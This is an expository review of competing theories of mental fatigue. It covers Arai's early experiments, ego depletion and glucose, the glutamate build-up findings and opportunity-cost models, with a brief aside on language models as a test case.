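# Resource-depletion and opportunity-cost theories of mental fatigue

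## What a theory of mental fatigue has to explain

Mental fatigue is the tired feeling, reduced willingness to continue and frequent drop in performance that follow sustained mental work. Researchers have measured it since the end of the nineteenth century and still disagree about its cause. Muscles tire at least partly because they burn stored sugar and fat as they contract, and a runner whose sugar stores run low slows down. It is less clear why thinking should tire anyone. The brain also burns glucose, but Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* that some of its largest demands come from vision. Yet everyday experience suggests that multiplying large numbers is more tiring than recognising faces, the opposite of what we would expect if fuel use alone caused mental fatigue.

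Two families of theory compete to explain mental fatigue. According to resource-depletion theories, hard thinking uses up part of a limited store that later thinking depends on, or leaves behind waste that interferes with it. In opportunity-cost theories, nothing runs out, and the tired feeling is a signal that attention or time would now be better used on something else. The opportunity cost of a task is the value of the best alternative use of whatever the task occupies.

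Both families of theories are mainly about cognitive control, the ability to override habits and distractions to act on a goal. For example, a driver who usually turns left for the office uses cognitive control to turn right for the dentist. Social psychologists call this ability self-control. Mental effort is the felt cost of keeping attention on a demanding task. Calling effort a cost is a little contentious, since *When do we experience effort?* (2026) argues against what it describes as a popular view, that effort signals the costs of carrying on. The definition used here assumes only that people would rather avoid effort, other things being equal.

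### Arai's multiplications

In 1909 Tsuru Arai, a Japanese doctoral student at Columbia University, began a series of experiments on mental fatigue with herself as the subject. She multiplied four-digit numbers in her head for up to eleven hours a day, pausing only to eat and to write down how long each problem had taken. According to DeBakcsy (2023), in *Tsuruko Haraguchi*, a biographical essay under Arai's married name, she chose mental multiplication because it has no physical component that could obscure the cause of her fatigue. Before and after the multiplication she translated German words into English, to test whether tiredness from one kind of work carried over to another. Later she also recorded her pulse and temperature, and in 1910 and 1911 she put more than two dozen other people through hours of arithmetic and memory tests.

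Tiredness did carry over, though not every time. Practice also made Arai better at the work, so fatigue and learning had opposite effects on her times. Modern papers still cite her thesis, *Mental fatigue* (1912), as evidence that long unbroken work makes people worse at it. But in most of the experiments she was the only subject, and she knew what she was looking for and had an unusual tolerance for tedium. Huxtable, White and McCartor (1945) repeated the procedure in *A re-performance and re-interpretation of the Arai experiment in mental fatigue*, but with only three subjects.

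Arai's supervisor, the psychologist Edward Thorndike, defined fatigue as "that diminution in efficiency which rest can cure", a definition Agrawal and colleagues quote. It rules out declines caused by forgetting or injury, because a break fixes neither. But it also means that someone who feels exhausted and still performs perfectly is not fatigued, and it doesn't explain why rest should cure anything.

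### The facts

Any theory has to first explain the feeling of mental fatigue, which can come on quickly. In *A Comparison of Experimental Methods to Induce Mental Fatigue*, Bach, Brandstetter and colleagues gave people a task adjusted to each person's ability. Sixteen minutes were enough to make them feel mentally tired and to slow their reactions, but did not make them more bored or sleepy. A theory should distinguish fatigue from boredom, the unpleasant state of wanting to do something satisfying and being unable to, because long laboratory tasks are usually dull and boredom can also impair performance.

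Performance often falls with time, but the size of the fall varies with the measure and the task. Mangin, Audiffren and colleagues (2022), in *A plausible link between the time-on-task effect and the sequential task effect*, cite an experiment in which three hours of work lengthened reaction times by 5.2 per cent and raised the number of missed signals by 71 per cent. On other tasks, performance does not fall. In sufficiently complex work, according to *Differential effects of prolonged work on performance measures in self-paced speed tests*, improvement through practice can cancel or outweigh the damage from fatigue. Steady performance may therefore conceal fatigue, so researchers should compare people who worked without a break with people who had one.

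Steinborn and Huestegge (2016), in *A Walk Down the Lane Gives Wings to Your Brain*, made that comparison with 900 sums. Participants judged whether each answer was right. Some sums were easy (4 + 5 = 9) and others were harder, longer chains (4 + 5 + 1 + 2 = 12). One group worked straight through, while the other had three-minute breaks after the 300th and 600th sums. Both groups got faster over time, and their average speeds across the session did not differ. However, the advantage of breaks grew with time, and it grew more for the hard sums (roughly 200 milliseconds per response) than for the easy ones (about 20). It made no difference whether people spent the breaks walking outdoors or watching a video.

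Hard tasks also feel more tiring. In *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction* (2026), people rated their fatigue about 25 per cent higher after the hard version of a multitasking test than after the easy version. The gap was about 16 per cent for the N-back, a memory test in which people compare each item with one shown a set number of steps earlier. A theory in which fatigue depends only on time spent cannot explain this.

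Recovery is less simple than Thorndike's definition suggests. *Persistence of Mental Fatigue on Motor Control* describes an experiment with three hour-long tasks. The feeling of fatigue stayed high for 10 minutes after a simple watch-and-respond task, 50 minutes after the Stroop task (naming the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue) and 60 minutes after a third task that also required control. Yet the researchers found no loss of vigilance half an hour after any of the tasks. An older experiment described in the same article suggests a slower recovery. After 30 minutes of mental addition, 30 minutes of rest did not remove the effects, and 60 minutes removed only part of them. Recovery time seems to depend on what researchers measure and how they measure it.

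Finally, rewards can restore some of the lost performance. Early researchers on continuous work noticed that people speed up when the finish is in sight, and called this the end spurt. In an experiment by Kool and Botvinick (2014), described by Agrawal and colleagues, people moved freely for an hour between a hard memory task and an easy one, and earned more the longer they spent on the hard one. Changing the rates of pay changed how they divided their time. This is evidence about what people choose to do, and only indirect evidence about what tired people can do, but it is a problem for the crudest form of each theory. If pay improves tired people's performance, they had not run out of the resource they needed. And if fatigue were only a signal about better alternatives, a large enough bonus should remove its effects entirely, but it would be surprising if any bonus could make Arai's eleventh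 hour as good as her first.

### Feeling, choice and ability

Much of the disagreement about fatigue comes from using one word for a feeling, a change in choices and a loss of ability. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* lists worse performance, lack of motivation and exhaustion as possible signs of mental fatigue, and these need not appear together. The feeling is what people report when asked how tired they are. Their choices have changed if, when free to decide, they stop sooner, pick the easier problem or take a small payment now over a larger one later. They have lost ability if they do worse even when trying their hardest. Arai had already covered the feeling of fatigue and the efficiency of mental functions in separate chapters.

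Ability is the hardest of these to measure, because a test score reflects both what a person can do and how willing they are to do it. A student who stops taking in a textbook at ten in the evening may have lost the capacity to follow it or may have stopped trying, and the exam mark is the same either way. Depletion theory in its simplest form predicts a loss of ability, while opportunity-cost theories predict that ability stays intact and the person's choices change.

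### Resources that run down and resources that are busy

"Limited resource" is similarly ambiguous, because the resource could be depletable or occupiable. Use reduces a depletable resource, and rest restores it. For example, an hour of video lowers a phone battery's charge, which stays lower until someone plugs the phone in. An occupiable resource is unavailable to others while in use and fully available afterwards. Only one person at a time can use the shower in a shared house, but it works just as well for the next person.

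Both kinds of limit make it hard to concentrate on two things at once. A resource that drains like a battery can explain by itself why people perform worse afterwards. But a resource that is only occupied, like a shower, is fully usable again as soon as it is free, so a theory based on one has to add something that changes over time, such as a growing number of tasks waiting to use it. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a complete opportunity-cost theory must say what the alternatives are and why fatigue grows over time. The two kinds of limit can also occur together. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* includes energy costs, opportunity costs and a limited number of processing units, and suggests that the units themselves may also weaken with long use.

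### The two-task experiment

Arai studied fatigue by keeping someone at one task and tracking the results over time. Since the 1990s social psychologists have relied on a different design. They randomly assign people to do either a task that demands self-control or an easier version or something undemanding. Then everyone does the same second task, which also demands self-control but is usually of a different kind. In the best-known example, hungry students had to eat radishes and resist chocolate before working on puzzles. If the group that did the demanding first task does worse on the second, researchers call the drop ego depletion. Using that name presupposes a theory, because the drop alone does not show that anything ran out.

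Mangin and colleagues combined this design with Arai's. Each of their 83 volunteers did a Stroop task for 30 minutes on one day and watched a nature documentary on another, each time then squeezing a handgrip at a fixed low force for as long as they could. Performance on the Stroop task worsened by about 3 per cent from the first quarter to the last, and people held the grip for about 8 per cent less time after the task than after the film. The people whose Stroop performance fell most also tended to have the largest drop in grip time, though the correlation was modest (0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match).

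How tired people said they felt had almost no relation to how much grip time they lost, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the feeling directly reflects the state of whatever the second task needs. Boredom also makes the result harder to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 100, the volunteers rated the Stroop task at 47 for boredom and the documentary at 22. When the researchers adjusted for boredom, the link between the two drops weakened to borderline statistical significance. Any two-task experiment can have this problem, because a first task that demands more control nearly always differs from its easy counterpart in other ways.

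Such experiments measure performance in different units, such as seconds of grip or number of puzzles solved, so researchers usually compare them using the effect size d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how widely scores spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose people solve 20 anagrams on average after an easy first task and 17 after a hard one, and the standard deviation in both groups is 5. Then d = (20 − 17) / 5 = 0.6. At that effect size, a random person from the easy-task group would outscore a random person from the hard-task group about 66 times in 100, compared with 50 if the first task made no difference. At d = 0.1, this would happen about 53 times in 100.

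A smaller d also takes more people to detect. An experiment needs about 45 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a d of 0.6 by the usual statistical standard, and nearly 1,600 in each to have the same chance of detecting a d of 0.1. The value of d depends on how a paper calculates it. Mangin and colleagues tested the same people twice and divided the average change by the spread of the individual changes, which gives 0.36 for the handgrip. Dividing by the spread between people, as in the anagram example, gives about 0.17 for the same result.

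### Why language models are a useful test case

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a network, called weights, until the network predicts the next token well. After that the weights normally stay fixed, and conversations with users do not change them. To write an answer, the model runs the text so far through the network to get one token, adds it to the text, and repeats. The maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once is its context window. Language models are useful to theories of human fatigue because the possible causes of fatigue change together in people. Someone five hours into a task has used energy, built up by-products, practised, grown bored and passed up other worthwhile activities, and no experiment can vary one of these while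 holding all the others fixed. A language model five hours into a task has the same weights as at the start, but it is working from different text. If its answers get worse as that text grows, wear on the weights cannot be the reason. Anyone who explains fatigue by the value of doing something else must also say what else the model could have been doing.

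## The case for a physical limit: spent energy and accumulated waste

### One store for every kind of self-control

The social psychologist Roy Baumeister published the radish experiment in 1998 with Ellen Bratslavsky, Mark Muraven and Dianne Tice, in *Ego Depletion: Is the Active Self a Limited Resource?* They asked 67 students to skip a meal before coming to the laboratory. Some then sat in a room that smelled of baking, in front of chocolate biscuits and a bowl of radishes, and were told to eat only the radishes. Others sat in the same room and ate the chocolate, and a comparison group skipped the food. Everyone then tried to trace geometric figures without lifting the pencil or going over a line twice. This was impossible, and the researchers timed how long people kept trying.

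The radish group gave up after 8.35 minutes on average, while the chocolate group lasted 18.9 minutes and the comparison group, which ate nothing, lasted 20.86. Since the comparison group lasted slightly longer than the chocolate group, the chocolate probably didn't make the difference by giving hungry people sugar or cheering them up. Something about eating radishes and leaving the chocolate alone seems to have made people quit early.

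Baumeister and colleagues concluded that resisting food and persisting at a puzzle draw on the same limited store. They used the name ego depletion in homage to Freud, who thought the self was partly composed of energy (Baumeister and Vohs, 2016). Muraven, Tice and Baumeister (1998) found a similar pattern with other tasks in *Self-Control as Limited Resource*. People who tried to regulate their feelings during an upsetting film had less physical stamina afterwards. Suppressing forbidden thoughts made people give up sooner on unsolvable anagrams, and in another experiment it made people worse at hiding their amusement.

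The argument for a single store depends on the variety of tasks. Suppressing a thought and hiding a smile have little in common except that both involve overriding an impulse. If self-control were a skill, like typing, using it for a few minutes should make no difference to how well people do on the next task. If using it put people into a state of readiness, they should do better. If it drew on a shared store that runs down, they should do worse.

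However, a change in willingness would also carry over from one kind of task to another. Several of these experiments measured how long people kept working on an impossible task, and people can give up on such a task early without having lost any ability. Someone who has spent five minutes eating radishes beside a plate of chocolate may quit because they feel they have done enough for the experimenter.

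### Was the store made of sugar?

The store was at first a metaphor, but in the 2000s some researchers proposed that it consisted of glucose. According to Scientific American's *Why Thinking Hard Wears You Out*, early experiments found that blood glucose fell after a demanding task and that a sugary drink improved performance. Later experiments failed to reproduce those findings. The cognitive neuroscientist Antonius Wiehler told the magazine that all the studies together showed no effect on average. Baumeister's group has also accepted that the fall in blood glucose does not replicate consistently, but still links willpower to glucose.

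A rough calculation shows why a fall in blood glucose would be surprising. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so in five minutes it uses about 1.4 kilocalories, the energy in roughly a third of a gram of sugar. If a hard task raised the whole brain's consumption by 5 per cent, which is a generous estimate, it would use less than 0.02 grams of extra sugar. An adult's blood carries four or five grams of glucose, and the liver releases more when the level drops.

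Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) object to the glucose hypothesis on similar grounds in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*. They cite the widely shared view that the brain's total energy use stays roughly constant whatever a person is thinking about. They also argue that a general shortage of fuel should affect vision as much as self-control, yet resisting temptation does not noticeably impair people's vision. These arguments count against a shortage in the blood or across the whole brain, but they leave open a small local shortage, for instance of glycogen, a form of sugar stored next to neurons in support cells called astrocytes.

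### From exhaustion to conservation

Paying tired people improves their performance, which an empty store cannot explain. This was a more basic problem for the original theory than the identity of the fuel. Baumeister and his colleagues therefore revised the theory to say that tired people still have some of the resource left and hold back effort to conserve it.

Baumeister and Vohs suggest that the brain and related psychological systems monitor energy use and cut it when energy is being used at "an unsustainable rate", well before it runs out. People can still draw on what remains when demands are exceptionally high, the task matters a great deal, or they expect to replenish their energy soon. Similarly, a household with €400 left a week before payday stops eating out, even though it could afford a meal, but it still pays for car repairs and spends more freely the day before the salary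 arrives.

If people conserve self-control rather than simply exhaust it, those who expect to need it later should hold back more now. Muraven, Shmueli and Burkley tested this in 2006 by telling some people that another self-control task was still to come. Among people who had already used self-control, those who expected to need it again did worse on the task in between than those who expected nothing further. Exhaustion alone could not explain this difference, because both groups had done the same work up to that point and differed only in what they expected.

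The revision makes the theory harder to test, though. A defender can explain a tired person's poor performance as saving energy, and good performance as a judgement that the task was worth the effort. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure the energy store separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Blood glucose would have served as that measure if the early findings had held up.

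Baumeister, André, Southwick and Tice restated the theory in *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024). They kept the limited energy resource and its link with glucose, emphasised conservation, and extended the theory to decision making, planning and taking the initiative. They also recommend longer and stronger first tasks to make sure that people are tired, and suggest that chronic ego depletion may occur in conditions such as burnout. They think the alternative explanations have largely failed and the effect's replicability is well established. The claim about replicability is hard to reconcile with large replications across many laboratories, which found effects close to zero. The advice about longer tasks seems sound whether or not the effect replicates, since few people would expect a five-minute task to exhaust a healthy student.

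### Processing units that weaken with use

Two of those four researchers had already worked on a version of the theory that does not need a fuel. Nathalie André, Michel Audiffren and Baumeister proposed it in *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* in 2019. They accept that people decide how much effort to make by weighing costs against benefits, but argue that the importance of each cost depends on the situation. Energy costs are high in a marathon and low in an hour of watching a screen for rare signals. Computational costs matter more in the screen task, and depend on factors such as how faint and rare the signals are. Opportunity costs are nearly zero when only one action can save your life, and they rise when someone working on a maths problem has a smartphone on the desk.

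In this model, the part of the brain that can wear out is a set of processing units in the salience network. André and colleagues identify these units with minicolumns, which are small vertical groups of neurons in the cortex. The units send a slow rhythmic signal that helps other parts of the brain pick out relevant information and ignore the rest. Watching a neutral wildlife film would recruit few units, but hiding all signs of sadness during a very sad film would recruit many more, even though the eyes and visual cortex do about the same work in both cases. The model can therefore explain why vision is less tiring than self-control.

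As described so far, these units are a resource that tasks can occupy, and their number is finite. But André and colleagues add that long or intense use weakens the connections between the units, which take time to recover after the task ends. They attribute this to a temporary change in how readily neurons fire in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

This could produce fatigue without any immediate drop in performance. Suppose someone has 100 units and a task needs the output of 60 fresh ones. After two hours, each unit works at 80 per cent of its original strength, so the person must recruit 75 of them to perform as well as before, and the task takes more effort. If the units fell to 50 per cent, the task would need 120, more than the person has, and performance would fall. An easy task that needed 20 fresh units would then need only 40, so the person could still do it as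 well as before.

This could explain why people can feel worn out while their scores hold steady, and why fatigue affects performance on hard tasks before easy ones. Unlike conservation alone, it is also a claim about ability. However, André and colleagues acknowledge an important difference from muscles. A muscle can tire until it stops working, but nobody has shown that this happens to cognitive control.

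There is some evidence that heavy use itself can wear down a brain network. *Neural fatigue by passive induction*, a study whose design and main analyses were preregistered, exposed people repeatedly to visual stimuli that required no response. The researchers concluded that overwork can fatigue specific networks even when the use is passive. They could not say whether the cause was sugar metabolism, a build-up of by-products or small patches of cortex going briefly into a sleep-like state. The result suggests that fatigue is not confined to cognitive control, so a theory that explains why only control is tiring may rest on a false premise.

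### Six hours of letters

Most ego-depletion experiments try to tire people in a few minutes. Bastien Blain, Guillaume Hollard and Mathias Pessiglione (2016) instead gave people more than six hours of memory and task-switching exercises, roughly a working day. One group did hard versions, another did easy versions for the same length of time, and a third had leisure time. At intervals, all three groups chose between a smaller sum of money immediately and a larger sum later.

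The researchers had trained people so that they began the day with about 95 per cent correct answers and took the immediate money about half the time. Pessiglione (2024) summarised the results in a lecture at the Collège de France. People who did the hard tasks became more likely to take the immediate money, but they did not get worse at the tasks. Brain scans showed falling activity in one part of the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area on the side of the frontal lobe that people use both for tasks like these and for resisting immediate rewards. People whose activity fell more also tended to shift more towards the immediate money.

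Wiehler and colleagues then looked for a chemical reason. They had 24 people do hard tasks and 16 do easy ones for 6.25 hours, with short breaks. A new letter appeared every 1.6 seconds, about 8,400 in total. In one task, the letter's colour determined whether people judged it as a vowel or consonant, or as upper or lower case. The colour changed 12 times in every 24 letters in the hard version and once in the easy version. In the other task, the N-back, people judged whether each letter matched the one three letters earlier (hard) or the one just before it (easy). Pay rose with accuracy, and someone who averaged 90 per cent correct received €50.

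After every 24 letters, participants made four choices, each between a small reward with little or no drawback and €50 with a larger one. The drawback could be a delay of up to a year, half an hour of further mental work, half an hour on an exercise bike, or a risk of getting nothing. The researchers had adjusted the small rewards for each person so that everyone started the day choosing the small reward about half the time.

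Accuracy fell slightly in both groups but stayed above 80 per cent all day, with no sign of a larger drop in the hard group. Reported tiredness also rose at about the same rate in both. Only the hard group shifted towards less demanding options, making around 10 per cent more impulsive choices than the easy group, according to BrainFacts' *Glutamate Buildup in Prefrontal Cortex May Indicate Mental Fatigue* (2022). Both groups had spent the same time on similarly repetitive work, so time alone cannot explain the difference, and boredom probably doesn't either.

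A mathematical model of the choices showed what kind of shift this was. For delayed money, the model values a reward R after a delay D at V = R × e^(−kD), where a larger k means the person is less patient. The probability of choosing the low-cost option is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), with x = β(V_low − V_high) + b. V_low and V_high are the values of the low-cost and high-cost options, β measures how consistently the person picks the more valuable one, and b is a bonus for the low-cost option that doesn't depend on either value. If the two options are equally valuable, the person chooses the low-cost one 50 per cent of the time when b is zero and about 60 per cent of the time when b is 0.4.

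Wiehler and colleagues found that b grew in the hard group, as if tired people subtracted a fixed amount from the value of any option that required them to wait or work. They found no reliable change specific to that group in patience (a higher k means less patience) or consistency (a lower β means more erratic choices). The penalty on waiting and work did not apply to risky options, which fits the idea that self-control had become harder to exert, because playing a lottery takes none. People's pupils also widened less as they made these choices late in the day, a sign that they were putting less effort into deciding.

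### Why glutamate?

Glutamate is the main chemical that neurons use to excite one another. Cells also use it to make proteins, but too much of it outside cells disrupts signalling and, in severe cases, can damage neurons. Support cells normally take up released glutamate and convert it into a related chemical, glutamine. Hours of heavy firing might therefore leave too little glutamate inside neurons or too much outside them.

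To look for this, Wiehler and colleagues used magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which estimates how much of a chemical is present in a block of tissue. They scanned people at the start, middle and end of the day, measuring one block of 35 by 25 by 15 millimetres in the left lateral prefrontal cortex and another in the primary visual cortex. The visual cortex had also been busy all day because people were staring at letters. If hard control work was the cause, glutamate should have differed between the groups only in the prefrontal cortex.

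By the end of the day, the hard group had about 8 per cent more glutamate in the prefrontal block than the easy group, BrainFacts reports, with no reliable difference in the visual cortex. Spectroscopy cannot separate glutamate inside cells from glutamate outside them, so the researchers also measured how freely glutamate and glutamine moved. Molecules move more easily between cells than inside them. Movement increased over the day in the hard group's prefrontal cortex and stayed steady in the easy group's, as one would expect if glutamate was building up outside the cells.

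Wiehler and colleagues had expected glutamate concentration to rise in the hard group and stay level in the easy group, but it stayed roughly level in the hard group and fell in the easy group. Glutamate has to be scaled against another chemical in the same tissue, and the end-of-day difference between the groups was statistically significant with only two of the three chemicals the researchers tried.

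They explain the fall with a simple model. In each period, the brain clears a fixed fraction of the glutamate present, and more is added depending on how much control the person is using. Suppose the brain clears 20 per cent per period. If hard work adds 20 units, a level of 100 stays at 100, because the brain clears as much as the work adds. If easy work adds only 15, the level falls from 100 to 95, then to 91, and eventually settles at 75. On this view, everyone arrived in the morning with high glutamate, perhaps because an unfamiliar scanner and new instructions demanded control, and only the easy group had a chance to recover.

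This explanation is plausible, but the researchers came up with it after seeing the data. It is also hard to reconcile with their measure of movement, which rose in the hard group and did not fall in the easy group. To fit both measurements, they had to give the model different settings for each, including different levels at the start of the day.

### What a correlation with glutamate cannot show

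Even a clear rise in glutamate would not show that glutamate changed anyone's choices. Wiehler and colleagues call their results "only correlational". Hard work may raise glutamate and separately make people favour easy options, through some other chemical or none. The team's scans could not reliably measure GABA, the main chemical that inhibits neurons. A convincing test would change how quickly the brain clears glutamate while keeping the work the same, and measure whether people's choices changed. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Does a Long Day of Thinking Tire You Out?* quotes Wiehler as saying that science is still far from showing that hard mental work causes a toxic build-up.

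A difference of 8 per cent is not clearly a sign of trouble, either. Harald Möller, a physicist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences in Leipzig, says in The Star's *Why concentrating for long periods makes us tired* (2022) that researchers have often seen glutamate rise by several per cent under stimulation. Some of those rises occurred in the visual cortex while people were just looking at something. If a rise of that size is part of normal activity, proponents of the theory need to explain why it becomes a problem in the prefrontal cortex. Wiehler and colleagues say they do not know why control regions would accumulate more glutamate than the visual cortex, or how the brain would detect the level.

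Differences between individuals offer a little support. In the hard group, people whose glutamate and glutamine moved more freely by the end of the day also tended to shift further towards low-cost options (a correlation of 0.43). For glutamate concentration the correlation was 0.30, which could easily be chance in a group this small. Wiehler and colleagues reply that their theory predicts a weak correlation, because if the brain cuts back on control whenever glutamate gets too high, the level should stay within limits. The reply is fair, but it makes glutamate levels alone a poor test of the theory. An experimenter would have to prevent people from cutting back, for instance by paying them enough to keep using control, and see whether the level climbed.

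### Later tests

The shift in choices has held up best. Vikram Chib's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University found much the same change using a different procedure. Researchers there scanned people before and after bouts of tiring mental work. *The Neurobiology of Cognitive Fatigue and Its Influence on Effort-Based Choice* reports that tired people more often turned down larger rewards that required more effort.

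The findings on brain activity are less consistent. Blain, Hollard and Pessiglione found less activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex as people tired, but Chib's team found more. Neuroscience News' *Brain Fatigue* reports that activity in this area and in the right insula, a region deep inside the cortex, rose with people's feelings of fatigue. Roose, Schampheleer and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine scanning studies with 235 participants in *Mental fatigue and brain activation using prolonged task-based fMRI* and also found that fatigue usually went with higher prefrontal activity. Both patterns could occur if tired people use their prefrontal cortex more to keep up on a task with a clear payoff, as the integrative model suggests, and less when choosing between options with no correct answer. This explanation is a guess, but most of the scanning evidence goes against treating lower prefrontal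 activity as the defining sign of fatigue.

Few researchers have tested the glutamate finding. *Disentangling metabolic and neurovascular timescales supporting cognitive processes* measured glutamate and glutamine together in the left prefrontal cortex while people did memory tasks of varying difficulty. It found no significant effect of difficulty, although the balance between these chemicals and GABA did change. This is weak evidence against Wiehler's account, because only 12 of 25 people produced usable data and the tasks did not last all day. *Characterization of glutamatergic changes associated with mental fatigue* (Read, Lamalle and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer test designed at the University of Liège. The researchers plan to give 50 adults either a fast, difficult memory task or a slow, easy one, adjusted to each person's ability, and to scan them in a stronger magnet during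 the task and while they rest afterwards. They predict that glutamate and glutamine will rise faster in the difficult condition and partly fall with rest. The rest period is valuable because a physical account of fatigue should also explain recovery, which Wiehler and colleagues did not measure.

Indirect support comes from patients with multiple sclerosis and long COVID. *EEG-based frontal excitation/inhibition balance as an objective biomarker for cognitive fatigue* reports that people who felt more fatigued had brain-wave patterns that suggest more excitation relative to inhibition. The pattern was strongest over the left prefrontal cortex, and the groups did not differ in this way at the back of the head. Too much glutamate outside neurons could produce that pattern, but so could too little GABA, and illness may alter both for reasons unrelated to mental work. The patients also reported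 their own fatigue, and in the experiment by Wiehler and colleagues, reported fatigue did not depend on whether people had done the hard or easy tasks.

Instead of glutamate, other researchers favour adenosine, a by-product of energy use whose effects caffeine blocks, or fragments of a protein called beta-amyloid. *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery* proposes the regulation of ions, electrically charged particles, in the fluid between brain cells. All of these proposals share the idea that neurons change their surroundings when they fire and that the brain needs time to restore those surroundings.

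### A rising price instead of an empty tank

Pessiglione, Blain, Wiehler and Naik defend the by-product account in *Origins and consequences of cognitive fatigue* (2025), with glutamate as the leading candidate. Their theory depends more on the by-product's effect than on which chemical it is. According to *Is your brain tired?*, a 2025 feature by Lynne Peeples in *Nature*, Pessiglione and Chib are among the researchers who think that chemical changes in control regions alter how the brain weighs the benefits of effort against its drawbacks. The changes could come from waste or from depleted energy stores. In either case, hard work makes further control more burdensome, so people use less of it.

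If fatigue were a hard limit, tired people would be unable to continue however much they wanted to. If it instead raised the benefit needed to justify mental effort, they would give up only the effort that was no longer worthwhile. In Wiehler's experiment, people earned money for correct answers and kept answering correctly for more than six hours. They had much less reason to think hard about whether to take a small sum now or €50 later, and their behaviour changed on those choices. The second account can also explain why a bonus improves tired people's performance, since a larger reward can justify more effort. It allows for a limit as well, because the reward needed may eventually exceed anything an experimenter is willing to pay.

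In this form, the physical theory agrees with its rival that fatigue is part of a decision about whether to carry on, but they disagree about why carrying on becomes less attractive. Wiehler and colleagues argue that a theory with no physical cost leaves fatigue without a purpose, because a person could switch to something better without first feeling exhausted. They also point to burnout and depression, in which fatigue keeps people from enjoying the opportunities it is supposed to free them for. The argument from illness is weaker than it looks, because a useful signal can malfunction. Pain has a protective function even though chronic pain can persist long after an injury has healed.

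A better way to separate the theories is to ask what fatigue depends on. If by-products cause it, fatigue should depend on how hard someone has recently worked their brain's control regions and how long they have had to recover. It should keep rising through a long task even in an empty room with nothing else to do, and it should persist when the person moves on to something they enjoy that also takes concentration.

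## The case for fatigue as a signal of opportunity cost

According to an opportunity-cost theory, someone doing sums should tire faster in a room with a television than in an empty one, because the television gives them something better to do. Robert Kurzban, Angela Duckworth, Joseph Kable and Justin Myers set out the best-known theory of this kind in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (2013). The journal published it with commentaries in which other researchers raised some of the sharpest objections to the theory.

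### How the signal would work

The theory starts from a limit on how many demanding tasks people can do at once. Most people can talk while walking, but few can write an email while multiplying 47 by 36, because both tasks need cognitive control. Kurzban and colleagues treat the mechanisms of control as a resource that is unavailable to other tasks while in use, like the shower in a shared house.

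Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, suggest that the brain has a limited number of these mechanisms because different tasks share the same mental representations. Sharing helps people apply what they learn in one task to another, but it also makes the tasks interfere with each other when someone does them together. For example, a person who types while listening to a conversation may type a word they have just heard. Doing one demanding task at a time avoids this interference.

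While someone uses these mental mechanisms for one task, they give up whatever else the mechanisms could have done. Kurzban and colleagues propose that the mind keeps comparing the estimated value of the current use with that of the next-best one. People aren't aware of the calculation, but they feel its result as effort, boredom or fatigue. This unpleasant feeling motivates them to move some or all of their attention elsewhere, and their performance on the original task falls.

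Suppose an accountant is checking invoices when a friend messages them. Replying would be more enjoyable than checking another invoice, so the invoices start to feel like hard work. The accountant's mind drifts to the message and they miss an error. They are still just as able to find errors, and would probably start finding them again if someone offered €50 for each one.

The opportunity-cost model would also explain why revising a manuscript can feel unpleasant even though it helps a researcher's career. Kurzban and colleagues raise this puzzle about their own work, since one might expect revising to feel good, as eating does. According to the model, it feels unpleasant because the researcher is giving up other things to do it.

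### When to stop proofreading

Suppose Maya is proofreading a report. The most serious mistakes are in the opening pages, so the value of the work to her falls from 20 points an hour at the start to 20 − 8t points an hour after t hours. She could instead ring a friend, which would be worth 10 points an hour at any time.

| Hours spent | Proofreading | Ringing a friend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
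| 0 | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 10 | +6 |
| 1 | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| **1.25** | **10** | **10** | **0 (switch)** |
| 1.5 | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | −6 |

Maya should switch after an hour and a quarter. Over two hours, switching then gives her 26.25 points, while proofreading the whole time gives her 24. In general, the best time to switch is after (v − a) / d hours, where v is the starting value of the current task, a is the value of the alternative, and d is how fast the current task loses value.

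The value of ringing the friend never changes in this example. If effort depended on that value alone, proofreading would feel no harder after two hours than at the start. The theory can explain why fatigue builds up only if effort depends on the comparison between the two activities, or if the value of ringing the friend rises over time.

### Phones, bonuses and daydreams

The same formula gives the model's main predictions. If Maya puts her phone on the desk and her best alternative becomes worth 14 points an hour, she should want to stop after 45 minutes, even if she never touches the phone. *Kurzban et al. on opportunity cost models of mental fatigue*, a forum post about the theory, describes a similar childhood memory. A single library book was easy to get engrossed in, but with several to choose from, the writer would look at each briefly and finish none.

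However, a phone on the desk doesn't separate the theories well. Ignoring it takes self-control, so a depletion theorist would also expect Maya to tire sooner. A better experiment would change the value of the alternative without giving participants a temptation to resist.

Rewards should have the opposite effect. A bonus worth 4 points an hour would keep Maya proofreading for an hour and three quarters, and it should work at once, without food or rest. The model also predicts that fixed payments will do little to prevent fatigue. As *Feeling the force* explains, the balance of costs and rewards worsens the longer someone works for the same reward. Many laboratory volunteers are in this position, since they get the same fee however carefully they work in the last half hour.

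Tasks that leave some capacity spare should feel easier, because people can daydream while doing them. Suppose someone has 10 units of capacity, and each unit they use for daydreaming is worth one point. They give up 6 points by doing a 2-back memory task that takes 6 units, and 9 points by doing a 3-back task that takes 9. The harder task therefore has a higher opportunity cost, even though the alternative in both cases is daydreaming.

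Otto and colleagues point out that this explanation depends on how people divide their capacity. If daydreaming needed someone's full attention, both tasks would rule it out and should feel equally effortful. But people rate the N-back as more effortful at higher levels, and they will give up money or accept physical pain to avoid the hardest ones. The model can account for this if we assume that daydreaming uses whatever capacity is left over, but Otto and colleagues worry that a theory with so much freedom to define the alternative may fit almost any result.

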